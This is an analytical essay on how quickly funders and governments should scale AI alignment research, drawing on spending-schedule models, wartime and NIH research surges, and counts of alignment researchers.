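Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, $S$. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so early efforts add little, later ones add a lot, and the last ones add little again. In the central case this chance would have been 10% if AGI had arrived in 2022. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

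$$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell(S(t)-S_0)}}\,e^{-0.02t}\,dt$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability density for AGI arriving at time $t$, and $\ell$ and $S_0$ set the steepness and position of the curve. The last factor is a 2% yearly discount, mainly for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

The best spending rate varied widely with the difficulty of the problem and the median date for AGI. These are the approximate average rates for 2022 to 2030, as percentages of the fund per year:

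| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% a year, and concluded that they should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. Difficulty has opposite effects in the top and bottom rows because of the S-shaped curve. When the problem is hard and AGI is far off, the funder does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but there is no time to do this if AGI is close.

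Compared with spending 4% every year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% (in relative terms) for a problem of medium difficulty and a 2030 median, by 15% for a 2040 median, and by less than 2% for a hard problem and a 2050 median. The size of the fund mattered more. A fund ten times as large raised the discounted chance of success from 32% to 67%, and one a tenth as large lowered it to 9%. If these figures are roughly right, attracting new money is worth more than perfecting the spending schedule for existing money.

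These figures may be far from right. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his estimates, "sometimes no more". He later drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges and looked for simple rules that did well on average. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage rule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These lower rates came from a small number of simulations, but they are more believable than the 35%, which requires confidence that AGI is close and alignment is hard.

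Cook and Corlouer also tested what happens if a clear warning arrives shortly before AGI. A year's warning, during which the funder could spend a fifth of the remaining money, made the outcome 56% better. It also raised the best spending rate before the warning, though Hanson might have expected it to favour saving. That result depends on a guess, which Hanson would probably reject, that doubling the money spent after the warning adds less than 4% to the research done in that period. One reader found an error that made the value of spending after a warning depend on the units of money, and thought the model's mistakes made its numerical conclusions unreliable. The rates in the table assume no warning, so they don't rely on this part of the model.

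### The peak after the most likely date

Cook designed another model in the same work for groups of people instead of a fund. A group can build up capacity, such as skills, staff and trust, or use it up on work that helps immediately, which Cook called "crunching". In the model, capacity grows by 40% a year at first and 20% later. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the group should use up no more than about 3% of its capacity a year for now. If the median is 2030, it should use up between 5% and 10% a year. In every case, the heaviest crunching starts after the most likely year for AGI to arrive. One reader found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model.

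Cook fitted a skewed curve to people's AGI timelines, which puts the most likely year long before the median. For someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040 and 75% by 2060, the curve peaks in about 2027. Only about 13% of the probability falls before then, so a group that waits a few more years to grow is taking a modest risk. The assumption that capacity will keep growing by 20% a year for decades is weaker. A group that expects its growth to stall should start crunching sooner.

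### Why Dickens's funder spends more slowly

Michael Dickens reached much lower spending rates with a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. The model's funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. The date of AGI and the amount of research needed are both uncertain, and everyone dies if the research falls short. With a median date around 2050, the best rate peaks at about 3% a year. With a median a century away, it is best to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade.

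Much of the gap comes from how the models value money left over after AGI. Dickens's funder wants to survive and also to have money left for other good causes, while Cook and Corlouer's funder has no use for leftover money. In an earlier draft of Dickens's model, leftover money also had no value, and the best spending rates were far higher, sometimes reaching 100% of the budget.

The models also differ in how easily money becomes research. Dickens assumed that a funder can turn any sum into research instantly, so spending late wastes nothing unless AGI comes first. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder gets much less for its money if it spends quickly, and about half of its spending goes on influence, which becomes more expensive later. The funder's money also grows quickly at first, and their tests found that faster growth raised the best spending rate.

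Cook and Corlouer are closer to the truth about how easily money can buy research, since organisations cannot hire and train thousands of researchers at once. It is harder to say whether leftover money should count. Dickens noted that AGI might change the economy so much that charitable money becomes almost useless, which would raise his rates. He thought funders concerned with the long-term future were more likely than not spending too slowly.

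When a reader asked about labour instead of money, Dickens reran the model for a field with 1% of the capacity it needs, a 20% yearly return on building capacity, and a median date of 2050. In that scenario, the entire field should only build capacity until 2050. This makes sense only because the field has decades to grow. At 20% a year, it would take about 25 years to grow a hundredfold and would only triple in six.

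### What other funders will do

Dickens, like Cook and Corlouer, treated all AI safety donors as one person. That makes the problem solvable, but no real donor controls all the money. A donor who controls a small part of it has to guess what the others will do, and the others may change their plans in response. For this reason, one reader of Cook and Corlouer's work had modelled the question as a game between funders, and had reached different conclusions.

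The best annual spending rate for all funders together can be a poor guide for any one of them. Suppose the right overall rate is 12% and everyone is spending 3%. A donor with 1% of the money could spend all of it this year, and the overall rate would still be about 4%. That donor has little reason to save unless the others are about to speed up.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the fund grows in proportion to its current size, which leaves out new donors who arrive with their own money. They ran some rough tests with new donors arriving at a steady rate and doubted that this would change their advice much. Dai's argument suggests that new donors could change it, because if they will bring far more money than the field has now, today's donors should spend sooner, while money is scarce and theirs is worth most.

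Cook and Corlouer considered the model's treatment of research by outsiders its biggest weakness. The model can account for work by universities and AI companies only crudely, for example by using a higher discount rate to reflect the chance that somebody else solves the problem. Leaving outsiders out is harmless if they do very little, but if they do a great deal, the fund's spending schedule hardly matters. People who expect AI developers to solve alignment by themselves already believe the schedule hardly matters.

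### The same reasoning with today's timelines

In October 2022, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2040, 18 years away. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that by April 2026 it was 2032, six years away. The row in Cook and Corlouer's table closest to a six-year horizon is the one for 2030, which was eight years away when they wrote. Its best spending rates are 25–35%. The closest case in Dickens's model is a ten-year median, with a best rate of 5%.

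If investments return 8.5% a year, a funder who spends 3% of the fund at the start of each year will have 36% more money than today at the median date for AGI, six years from now. A funder who spends 5% a year will have 20% more, and one who spends 30% will have about a fifth of the original sum. The funder who spends 3% therefore has an even chance of holding over a third more money than now when AGI arrives, and that money may then have little use.

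However, several of the 2022 inputs are badly out of date. More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed a few weeks after Cook and Corlouer published. Applying their 15% share to the remaining wealth gives about $2.3 billion. In their model, halving the fund lowers the discounted chance of success from 32% to 22%. The 20% growth rate also relied on Bankman-Fried's fortune, though new donors may more than replace it by the time the money is needed. The 3% spending rate describes 2021 and 2022, not what Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) spends today.

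AI systems that can do research may weaken the case for speed. Cook and Corlouer assumed that AI's abilities do not affect the cost of safety research. If funders can soon rent thousands of capable AI researchers at a few days' notice, spending late becomes less wasteful, so it makes more sense to keep some money back.

Hiring delays are a reason to spend earlier. In both models, money produces research in the same period the funder spends it. If recruits take two years to become useful, a median date six years away leaves only four years for spending on them. But hiring delays also limit how much a funder can spend well. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that grant-makers seemed short of people to vet proposals and of projects that could grow. One of their readers suspected that funders were already paying for everything worth funding, and that lavish spending could damage the movement's reputation.

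Cook's *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022) also examined the effect of being wrong about timelines, comparing a median of 2027 with one of 2039. For a problem of medium difficulty, a funder who was nearly certain of the later date and then learned that the earlier one was right could improve the outcome by about 40% by changing their spending schedule. Correcting the opposite mistake improved it by about 20%. If alignment was hard, the most harmful mistake was false confidence in the earlier date, because the funder spent money that would have been useful later. Changing the funder's confidence in either date by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference.

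Ord now recommends planning for a very wide range of dates. *Broad Timelines* puts his 80% range at 3 to 100 years, according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but he still favoured a balanced portfolio. Such a balance is easier for the field as a whole to achieve than for one donor. With dates this uncertain, spending nearly everything within six years would be rash, but rates near the 8% from Cook's random trials look low if the median is 2032.

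### How much society should spend

Donors' funds are tiny compared with what governments could spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked what share of a country's income people should give up to reduce the danger, even if they care only about their own lives. He took the development of AI as given and supposed that it brings a single risk of extinction about ten years from now. The best share of income, $s$, then satisfies

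$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness of spending} \times \text{risk} \times \text{value of life}.$$

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious illustration assumed an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk, and a value of life equal to 180 years of average consumption, based on the $10 million per life that US agencies use. Multiplying these gives 0.018, so people should spend nearly 1.8% of national income every year.

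His full model gave 15.8% for the baseline case, and an average above 8% when he drew the inputs at random. The result was at least 1% in most cases. One per cent of US income is nearly $300 billion a year, more than 3,000 times the $80 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk in 2021.

These figures are so large mainly because lives are worth a lot, and they are little evidence of whether the money would work. In the baseline, Jones assumed that half of the risk is removable and that spending a year's national income would eliminate half of that removable part. He had no data for either figure. His equations imply that if a year's income would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable risk, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. The best amount therefore depends on how tractable the problem is, which is uncertain.

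The decision-maker in Jones's model represents the whole population, so there are no other funders to wait for or rely on. The model also treats the decade as a single period, so a dollar has the same effect whether it arrives in the first month or the last, and it leaves out hiring. A government that accepted his conclusion would still need to work out how quickly the field could grow.

Growiec and Prettner asked a similar question about a planner who acts for humanity as a whole. They found that such a planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build transformative AI at all if some of the risk could not be removed. The planner might choose to build it if extra wealth could make people better off without limit, but would still pay a lot for safety. Like Jones, they make a strong case that society underinvests in safety, but they do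 not show how much safety more money would buy.

### Spending computing power early

An AI company can shift computing power between projects much faster than a donor can build up a field. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The company takes 18 months to go from automating programming to building AI that outperforms the top human experts, and the chance of a catastrophe along the way is 75%.

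A regulator then lets the company divert more computing power from customers to safety, provided customers lose no more than the equivalent of 11.5% of the services they would have received in those 18 months. If safety research gets most of the extra power early on, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, or to 14% if it started at 25%. Early research is worth more because it protects against all the danger still to come, and because each unit of computing power is worth less to customers while the models are weaker.

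The high starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan doesn't present it as an estimate. The model leaves out donors and human recruits. It represents other companies only through a rule that no advance may be delayed by more than 12 months, since a rival could otherwise overtake. The results apply best if AI systems do most of the safety research, because extra computing power is much less useful to a team with too few people to design the experiments.

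### Delay as a substitute for faster mobilisation

These donors and planners could also try to delay the arrival of dangerous AI systems. Suppose a field has 200 researchers and five years left, and donors agree today to pay for 1,800 more, who need three years to become useful. The field will complete 4,600 researcher-years of work. If donors and organisations cut the lag to two years, the total rises to 6,400. If developers instead postpone the dangerous systems by a year, it rises to 6,600. A year of delay therefore adds about as much work as mobilising a year faster, and it also gives another year to work that must be done in sequence. But if nobody recruits the 1,800, the same delay adds only 200 researcher-years.

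In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treated the launch date as a choice and counted the harm from delay. He considered only the interests of people alive today, many of whom will die of age or disease before a later launch. If a successful launch raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching immediately would give them longer lives on average than never launching, unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded 97%. When Bostrom allowed people to wait while safety improved, the best delay was usually less than ten years, though it was longer when the initial risk was higher.

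The best delay also depends on how quickly research reduces the risk. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk and that, with Bostrom's 40-year life expectancy, about one person in 40 dies each year. Waiting a year lowers a typical person's chance of living through a successful launch by about two percentage points. If research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, the first year adds only one point, and waiting isn't worthwhile. If a larger field removes three-tenths each year, the first year adds six points. The best delay is then about three years, by which time the risk is down to 7%. Mobilisation therefore makes delay more valuable, up to a point. If progress is extremely fast, the best delay is short again because researchers soon remove most of the risk.

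Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much longer delays, but Bostrom left that view for later work. In many of the cases he considered, he favoured moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. During the pause, researchers could study the actual system, and the field would presumably be at its largest. He warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

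Another drawback of slowing down in Gan's model is that people spend longer living with each dangerous system before its successor arrives. Even so, Gan calculated that slowing capability research to free computing power for safety harms customers less than taking that power from them directly, once the research uses more than about 64% of the total. According to one leading company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers.

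*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress and for using the time gained for safety research. It proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to the first part on its own. Evaluators may make a slowdown easier to verify, but the extra time for recruiting and research would have to come from the other two parts, which depend on competitors and governments.

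## Historical studies of research fields that grew quickly

Governments have several times tried to make research grow much faster than it otherwise would have. The United States doubled its medical research budget in five years around 2000. In 1940 and 1941, it put most of its leading physicists to work on military problems within sixteen months, and in 2020 researchers from almost every discipline turned to COVID-19. Some of these efforts had very large effects and others made very little measurable difference, so it matters which of them an expansion of alignment research would resemble.

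### What extra money buys when people are scarce

A research budget can double without the amount of research doubling, because most of the money pays people. If qualified people are few and take years to train, funders who suddenly have more to spend mainly bid up salaries. Using US survey data on pay, Goolsbee (1998) found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such rise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on the study. This makes it more likely that the spending caused the rises, since a general boom in technical pay would have reached those engineers too.

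Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research spending works may be 30 to 50% too high. If he is right, between a quarter and a third of the research a new programme appears to buy is higher pay for people who would have done research anyway. Firms without government money also have to match the new salaries, so they do less research.

It's unclear how far this applies to alignment. The field employs a tiny share of the people who work on machine learning, so donors could hire many more of them without raising pay across the profession. But AI developers' spending now raises the pay that universities and non-profits have to offer, much as the defence budget raised pay in Goolsbee's data. Higher pay should eventually attract more people into the work, but a doctorate takes about five years. With a deadline that may be six years away, most of the extra people would have to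 come from neighbouring fields.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, increased its spending from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied this increase in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* because Congress was considering a similar one for physics and related subjects. After inflation, the NIH budget grew by 76% in five years, compared with 40% over the previous decade. The growth then stopped, and by 2007 the budget was worth 6.6% less than in 2004.

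It was hard to show that the doubling of the NIH budget had produced more science. US laboratories' output of biomedical papers grew at a steady rate after 1999, and medicine and biology did not gain a larger share of American scientific articles despite receiving a larger share of the money. A study by Jacob and Lefgren compared scientists who had narrowly won an NIH grant with others who had narrowly missed one, and found that winning made a small difference to how much they published.

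These findings don't prove that the money was wasted. Nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling, and paper counts don't measure quality. Freeman and Van Reenen were writing only five years after the doubling ended, which is early for medical research. Jacob and Lefgren's result is about individual grants, and a scientist who narrowly misses one can often find money elsewhere. Still, the NIH figures are a reason to doubt that doubling the budget for alignment research would double its output.

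The harm to young researchers is much better documented. During the doubling, laboratories took on many more postdocs, who have doctorates but only temporary jobs, while the number of senior scientists running laboratories barely changed. When growth stopped, more people competed for fewer grants. Between 2003 and 2006, the success rate of applications from people who had never held an NIH grant fell from 20.5% to 14.7%, and fewer of these people won grants in 2006 than in 1998, before most of the new money arrived. The rate for experienced researchers fell from 35.1% to 23.6%. Many researchers responded by applying more often. Only about 8% of new proposals succeeded at the first attempt in 2006, down from 17% three years earlier, so scientists spent more time writing applications and reviewing each other's.

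Freeman and Van Reenen explain the squeeze with a model that economists normally use for investment in factories. Let $K_t$ be the number of active researchers in year $t$, $I_t$ the number who enter that year, and $\delta$ the share who leave. Then

$$K_t = I_t + (1-\delta)K_{t-1}.$$

A hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers that loses 5% of them a year needs 50 entrants a year to stay the same size. If it doubles in five years by growing by 200 people a year, it needs 250 entrants in the first year and 290 in the fifth. If growth then stops, it needs only 100 in the sixth. Openings fall by almost two-thirds without any budget cut, which hurts the people who began training during the boom. At the NIH, a real-terms cut then made this worse.

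The two economists also assume that disruption rises faster than the speed of growth, so that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If the cost of adding people rises with the square of the number added each year, then adding $N$ people in $T$ equal yearly steps costs

$$T \times c\left(\frac{N}{T}\right)^2 = \frac{cN^2}{T},$$

where $c$ sets the scale of the disruption. Growing in five years therefore costs twice as much as growing in ten. They advise governments to decide how much research they want in the long run and move towards it gradually.

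That is good advice for medicine, which has no deadline. Suppose a field has a deadline six years away, and 1,800 people are to join it in equal groups at the start of each year. If they all join within two years, they do 9,900 researcher-years of work before the deadline, compared with 6,300 if they join over six years. The faster schedule gets 57% more work done but causes three times as much disruption. The faster schedule is probably better unless the disruption is severe, but nobody has measured how severe it would be in alignment.

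### Researchers who change subject

A field that cannot wait for new people to train has to attract people who already work on something else. The NIH sometimes does this by offering grants for a particular topic. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers described using these offers to measure what it costs to change a scientist's direction. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of NIH budget limits unrelated to the applicants. The winners published more than the losers, and the winners' papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

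Myers estimated that shifting a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which he called a small difference, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of his working paper reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), omits this figure from its abstract but still describes the costs of switching as large. It adds that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

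Alignment funders may be able to pay much less than this. NIH applicants are mostly established scientists with laboratories, equipment and half-finished projects, whereas a machine-learning graduate choosing a first job has much less to give up. The fading also matters less if forecasts of AGI in the early 2030s are about right, because a change of direction that lasts four or five years would cover most of the time before AGI arrives.

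*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill et al., 2025) analysed millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely their new paper was to become one of the most cited in its field. It measured how far they had moved by comparing the journals cited in the new paper with those the same people had cited before. The penalty appeared in nearly all fields, at every career stage and among more and less productive researchers, so it can't be explained simply by weaker researchers moving more. It has grown over the past five decades.

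The COVID-19 pandemic provided a harder test because it pulled researchers into a new subject for reasons that had little to do with how their previous work was going. Papers on the virus attracted a lot of attention, but researchers whose earlier work was furthest from the subject again tended to have less impact than those whose work had been close to it.

Citations are a poor measure of whether anyone helped to end a pandemic, and the total contribution can rise even if the average falls. If a newcomer's work is worth half as much as a specialist's, two newcomers are still worth recruiting when no more specialists exist. The finding matters more for choosing whom to recruit. An engineer who already trains language models can test a new way of supervising them using mostly familiar skills, but a physicist who takes up the theory of goals and agency has much more to learn and should probably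 expect a few unproductive years.

Researchers who move into a field also compete for attention there. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and the list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year. New papers were also less likely to displace older ones. They argue that readers faced with too many papers fall back on well-known work, so a good new idea doesn't get the attention it needs.

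Old and exhausted fields may also tend to be large, so size may not be the cause. The effect is strongest in fields that publish tens of thousands of papers a year. Alignment is much smaller, so for now the effect is a weak reason not to expand it. But if AI systems start to write much of the alignment research, the field could reach that size with few extra people.

### How the United States mobilised its scientists in 1940

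The Second World War is the best-known case of a government quickly moving scientists to new problems. In June 1940, Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution, persuaded President Roosevelt to create an eight-member committee of scientists and officials to organise military research. The committee had no precedent. A year later it became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that spending rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $39.6 million in the second and $142.5 million in the third. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, the work had already involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists.

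The agency grew this fast partly because it did hardly any research itself. It paid universities and companies to do it, and preferred those that needed the fewest new staff and buildings. One of its first acts was to survey which laboratories and researchers each institution had. It could review a proposal within a week, and work usually began on the basis of a letter, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. Contracts were short, often about six months, with an understanding that good work would continue. A donor to alignment today could copy most of this, which would shorten the delay between deciding to give and paying a researcher from months to days.

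Other advantages would be harder to copy. The government was conscripting more than ten million men, so nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform. Companies lent their best people at cost. Even so, good scientists were scarcer than money throughout the war, and the agency had to ration them between projects. Its work also disrupted other research. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, count managing such disruption as one of four main trade-offs in crisis research.

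Radar research shows that rapid growth can work well. Researchers understood the basic science before the war, and in the autumn of 1940 a British mission brought to the United States the cavity magnetron, a device that made powerful short-wave radar practical. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened that November with about 20 scientists. By January they were testing radar sets on the roof, and the laboratory eventually employed nearly 4,000 people. Each design built on the last, so the work was fairly serial, but this was a much smaller obstacle than it would have been if each cycle had taken a generation instead of a few months.

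### The Manhattan Project

People who want a crash programme for alignment are more likely to mention the Manhattan Project than radar. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944 and cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. The army organised it in the summer of 1942 and exploded the first atomic bomb less than three years later, on 16 July 1945.

Much of the physics behind the atomic bomb was done before the project received large-scale funding. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists soon realised that a chain reaction might be possible. In the summer of 1939, Roosevelt appointed a committee to study the subject. The work stayed small for the next two years, costing only a few hundred thousand dollars even after an independent group of physicists recommended a much stronger effort. Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush to go ahead in October 1941,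 when Bush could report promising laboratory results but could not say whether a full-scale attempt to separate uranium-235 would succeed.

By May 1942 there were five unproven ways of making material for an atomic bomb, and no one could tell which was best. Vannevar Bush's scientists proposed building pilot plants for all five. This was expensive, but choosing the wrong one might have delayed the bomb by years. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) describes paying for duplicate efforts as typical of crisis research, along with an emphasis on speed and coordination.

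In December 1942 a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, in a reactor that would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. The research agency abandoned two of the five methods in 1943 and handed its fission work over to the army on 1 May. By then it had signed contracts worth $19 million, about 1% of the project's eventual $2 billion cost. More than four-fifths of the $2 billion went on building and running the plants that made uranium and plutonium.

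Most of the 130,000 people were therefore doing industrial work that a large workforce can share. Their number is weak evidence about whether a surge of researchers produces new ideas, and anyone who cites it as a model for alignment should first identify which alignment work could be shared in the same way.

The project also solved a hard scientific problem late on. In 1944, physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, learned that plutonium from the reactors would start to react too early in the simple design they had planned. They reorganised the laboratory around a much harder design, which used explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides, and it worked in the July 1945 test. So a large group of exceptional people can solve a new problem in about a year, at least when they already know the subject and have a sound theory to work from.

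The theory was good enough for the United States to drop the other type of bomb, which used uranium, on Hiroshima without first testing a complete one, and it worked. Yudkowsky fears that alignment will also have to work on the first critical try. The bomb shows that this is possible with a mature theory, but alignment has no comparable theory yet.

### Wartime research that came too late

The same agency ran two programmes to produce penicillin at the same time, which makes comparing them unusually informative. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria growing, and an Oxford laboratory purified the active substance a decade later. One programme tried to grow much more of the mould, while the other tried to work out the molecule's structure and make it from chemicals.

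Growing the mould worked very well. Monthly output rose from 40 million units in 1942 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. One patient needed about a million units, so output went from enough for about 40 patients a month to enough for 650,000. The chemical programme involved nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Some of its scientists promised results within months, but it failed to find a practical method, and the agency closed it once natural penicillin was plentiful. Gross and Sampat mention unexpected scientific difficulties, too little sharing between British and American teams, and a shortage of penicillin to experiment on. The knowledge did help to produce useful new forms of the drug, but not until the 1950s.

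Running both programmes also reportedly made companies hesitate to build factories for growing mould, because a chemical method might make the factories worthless. Funders who back several approaches to alignment could face a smaller version of this problem if developers delay adopting one method while they wait for a better one.

The search for a new malaria drug did not produce one in time for use in the war. After Japan captured Java in 1942 and cut off the supply of quinine, the agency paid for tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The best result was chloroquine, which later transformed the treatment of malaria and saved many lives. During the war, soldiers relied instead on atabrine, an existing drug that the agency was also studying.

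During the Second World War, Vannevar Bush put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought it was more likely to be ready before the war ended. His colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, argued more generally that basic research should be done before a crisis, and that once the crisis comes people have to use the knowledge they have. For alignment, this means that researchers funded in a late surge would mostly develop ideas the field already had.

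### Whether alignment meets the conditions for a surge

Researchers working on radar, the atomic bomb and mass-produced penicillin had a clear target and learned quickly whether they were getting closer to it. Many people already had the necessary expertise, and a buyer had committed to using the result. The COVID-19 vaccines had the same advantages. Researchers had worked for years on related viruses and on the new type of vaccine, trials gave a clear answer within months, and the US government paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The doubling of the NIH budget had plenty of expertise behind it, but no particular target and no buyer waiting for a result.

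This list is less reliable than it looks because it comes from looking back at successes, and failed crash programmes attract fewer admirers and historians. The War on Cancer, which President Nixon began in 1971, was also inspired by the Manhattan Project, but cancer is still a leading cause of death. Much of what people know about the wartime agency comes from those who ran it, and Gross and Sampat warn that these accounts may reflect the writers' political aims. Three of the successes also came from a single war, when a frightened country was willing to fund almost anything.

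The conditions also do not guarantee success. The effort to synthesise penicillin had a precise target, capable chemists and an army that badly wanted the drug. It failed because the chemistry was harder than anyone expected, which no checklist would have revealed in advance. It is more reasonable to say that the conditions make a surge less likely to be wasted.

Alignment researchers have clear targets for some problems, such as reducing how often a model lies on a particular test or detecting a hidden goal that colleagues have deliberately trained into it. They have no agreed test for the problem as a whole, though perhaps this matters less than it seems. A field can make progress on a vague goal by solving precise problems along the way, and the wartime agency usually stated its objectives in general terms and left the methods to the researchers. But the agency could check its results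 directly, for example by seeing whether an aircraft had shown up on a radar screen.

Much alignment work gets fast feedback, since an experiment on a language model may take days or weeks, far less than a drug trial. But the failures researchers fear most may appear only in later, more capable systems, so experiments on today's models are like the animal tests in the malaria programme. Thousands of compounds were tested in animals and only 80 in people, because animal tests could rule out compounds cheaply but couldn't guarantee that the rest would work in humans. Malaria researchers could at least check their results in a few volunteers before an army took the drug. Alignment researchers may be able to do something similar if AI abilities rise gradually, since each new system would differ only slightly from the last one they tested, but not if abilities jump.

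Alignment looks strongest on expertise. Far more people can train and study large models than work on alignment, and for many experiments they would barely have to change direction. This is the best historical argument that fast recruitment would help a lot. It won't persuade people who think alignment still needs a new theory of minds and goals, because nobody can be an expert in a theory that hasn't been found. They would compare alignment in 2026 to nuclear physics before anyone had split the atom, when a hundred thousand workers would have had nothing to build. People who think the main ideas already exist would compare it to radar in late 1940, when the magnetron had already been invented.

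Each comparison may be right about a different part of the problem. If so, a surge of money and researchers would quickly improve methods for supervising and testing models but do much less for the theory. How much it raised the chance of success would then depend on whether good methods are enough without the theory, which the two sides dispute. The historical cases don't resolve this, but they suggest that theory has to be funded early, while money for engineering can come later.

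The last condition is a buyer for the research, and AI developers already want systems that follow instructions. Because only a few developers are at the frontier, alignment is easier to put into practice than a climate technology that millions of households and companies have to adopt. But developers' interests are narrower than the field's. They have good reason to adopt a method that makes a product more reliable, and much less reason to adopt one that makes it slower or delays its launch while a competitor goes ahead.

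Soldiers disliked the antimalarial drug atabrine because it discoloured their skin and upset their stomachs, and because they associated it, from rumour or experience, with a loss of virility. Generals were reluctant to force them to take it. Malaria fell sharply only after researchers had shown in 1943 that the drug was safe and effective and General MacArthur had in effect ordered his troops to use it. Similarly, developers may need a government order before they adopt an alignment method that has unpleasant side effects for them. If no government is willing to give that order, more researchers could find such a method sooner, but the systems people use might still be no safer.

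## Counts of alignment researchers and reports of what limits their growth

McAleese tried to count alignment researchers in 2022 and again in 2025, using the websites of the organisations they work for. He estimated that technical AI safety grew from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, and that non-technical work, such as policy research and advocacy, grew from about 100 to about 500.

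For the 2025 count, he used web searches and an AI research tool to look for organisations, and found about 70 that did technical work. He then went through their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed how many people at each worked full-time on safety. He published the whole list, so readers could find mistakes. One reader noticed that he had entered the same organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

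### How fast the field is growing

Doubling in three years means growing by about 26% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.26} \approx 10 \text{ years.}$$

The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus this April was 2032. By then, the field would have about 3,000 people, five times as many as in 2025.

The 26% growth rate may be too high, because the 2025 list probably includes organisations that already existed in 2022 but that McAleese missed then. If the field had 400 people in 2022, it grew by only 14% a year. He also fitted a curve to the numbers since 2010, which gave 21% a year. That figure is probably too low, because the curve counts each organisation's present staff from the year it was founded, which puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. One reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, while the curve gave about 50.

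AI companies have grown at a faster rate than any of these. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 in 2025, an average increase of 78% a year. The safety field can therefore double in size and still become smaller relative to the effort to build AI.

Much of the field's growth has come from new organisations. More than a third of the people on McAleese's list work at organisations founded in 2023 or later, including 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute and 31 at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

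### Whom the count misses

Because McAleese counted people at organisations known for AI safety, he missed university researchers who do similar work under another name. A member of one university group said the group had about 18 people, not the 10 he listed, and that he left out many Chinese groups. His figures for AI companies also look low, with 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A press count found about 373 full-time safety staff at four AI companies, including roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The two counts probably used different definitions, but using the press figure for OpenAI alone would raise McAleese's technical total by nearly a third.

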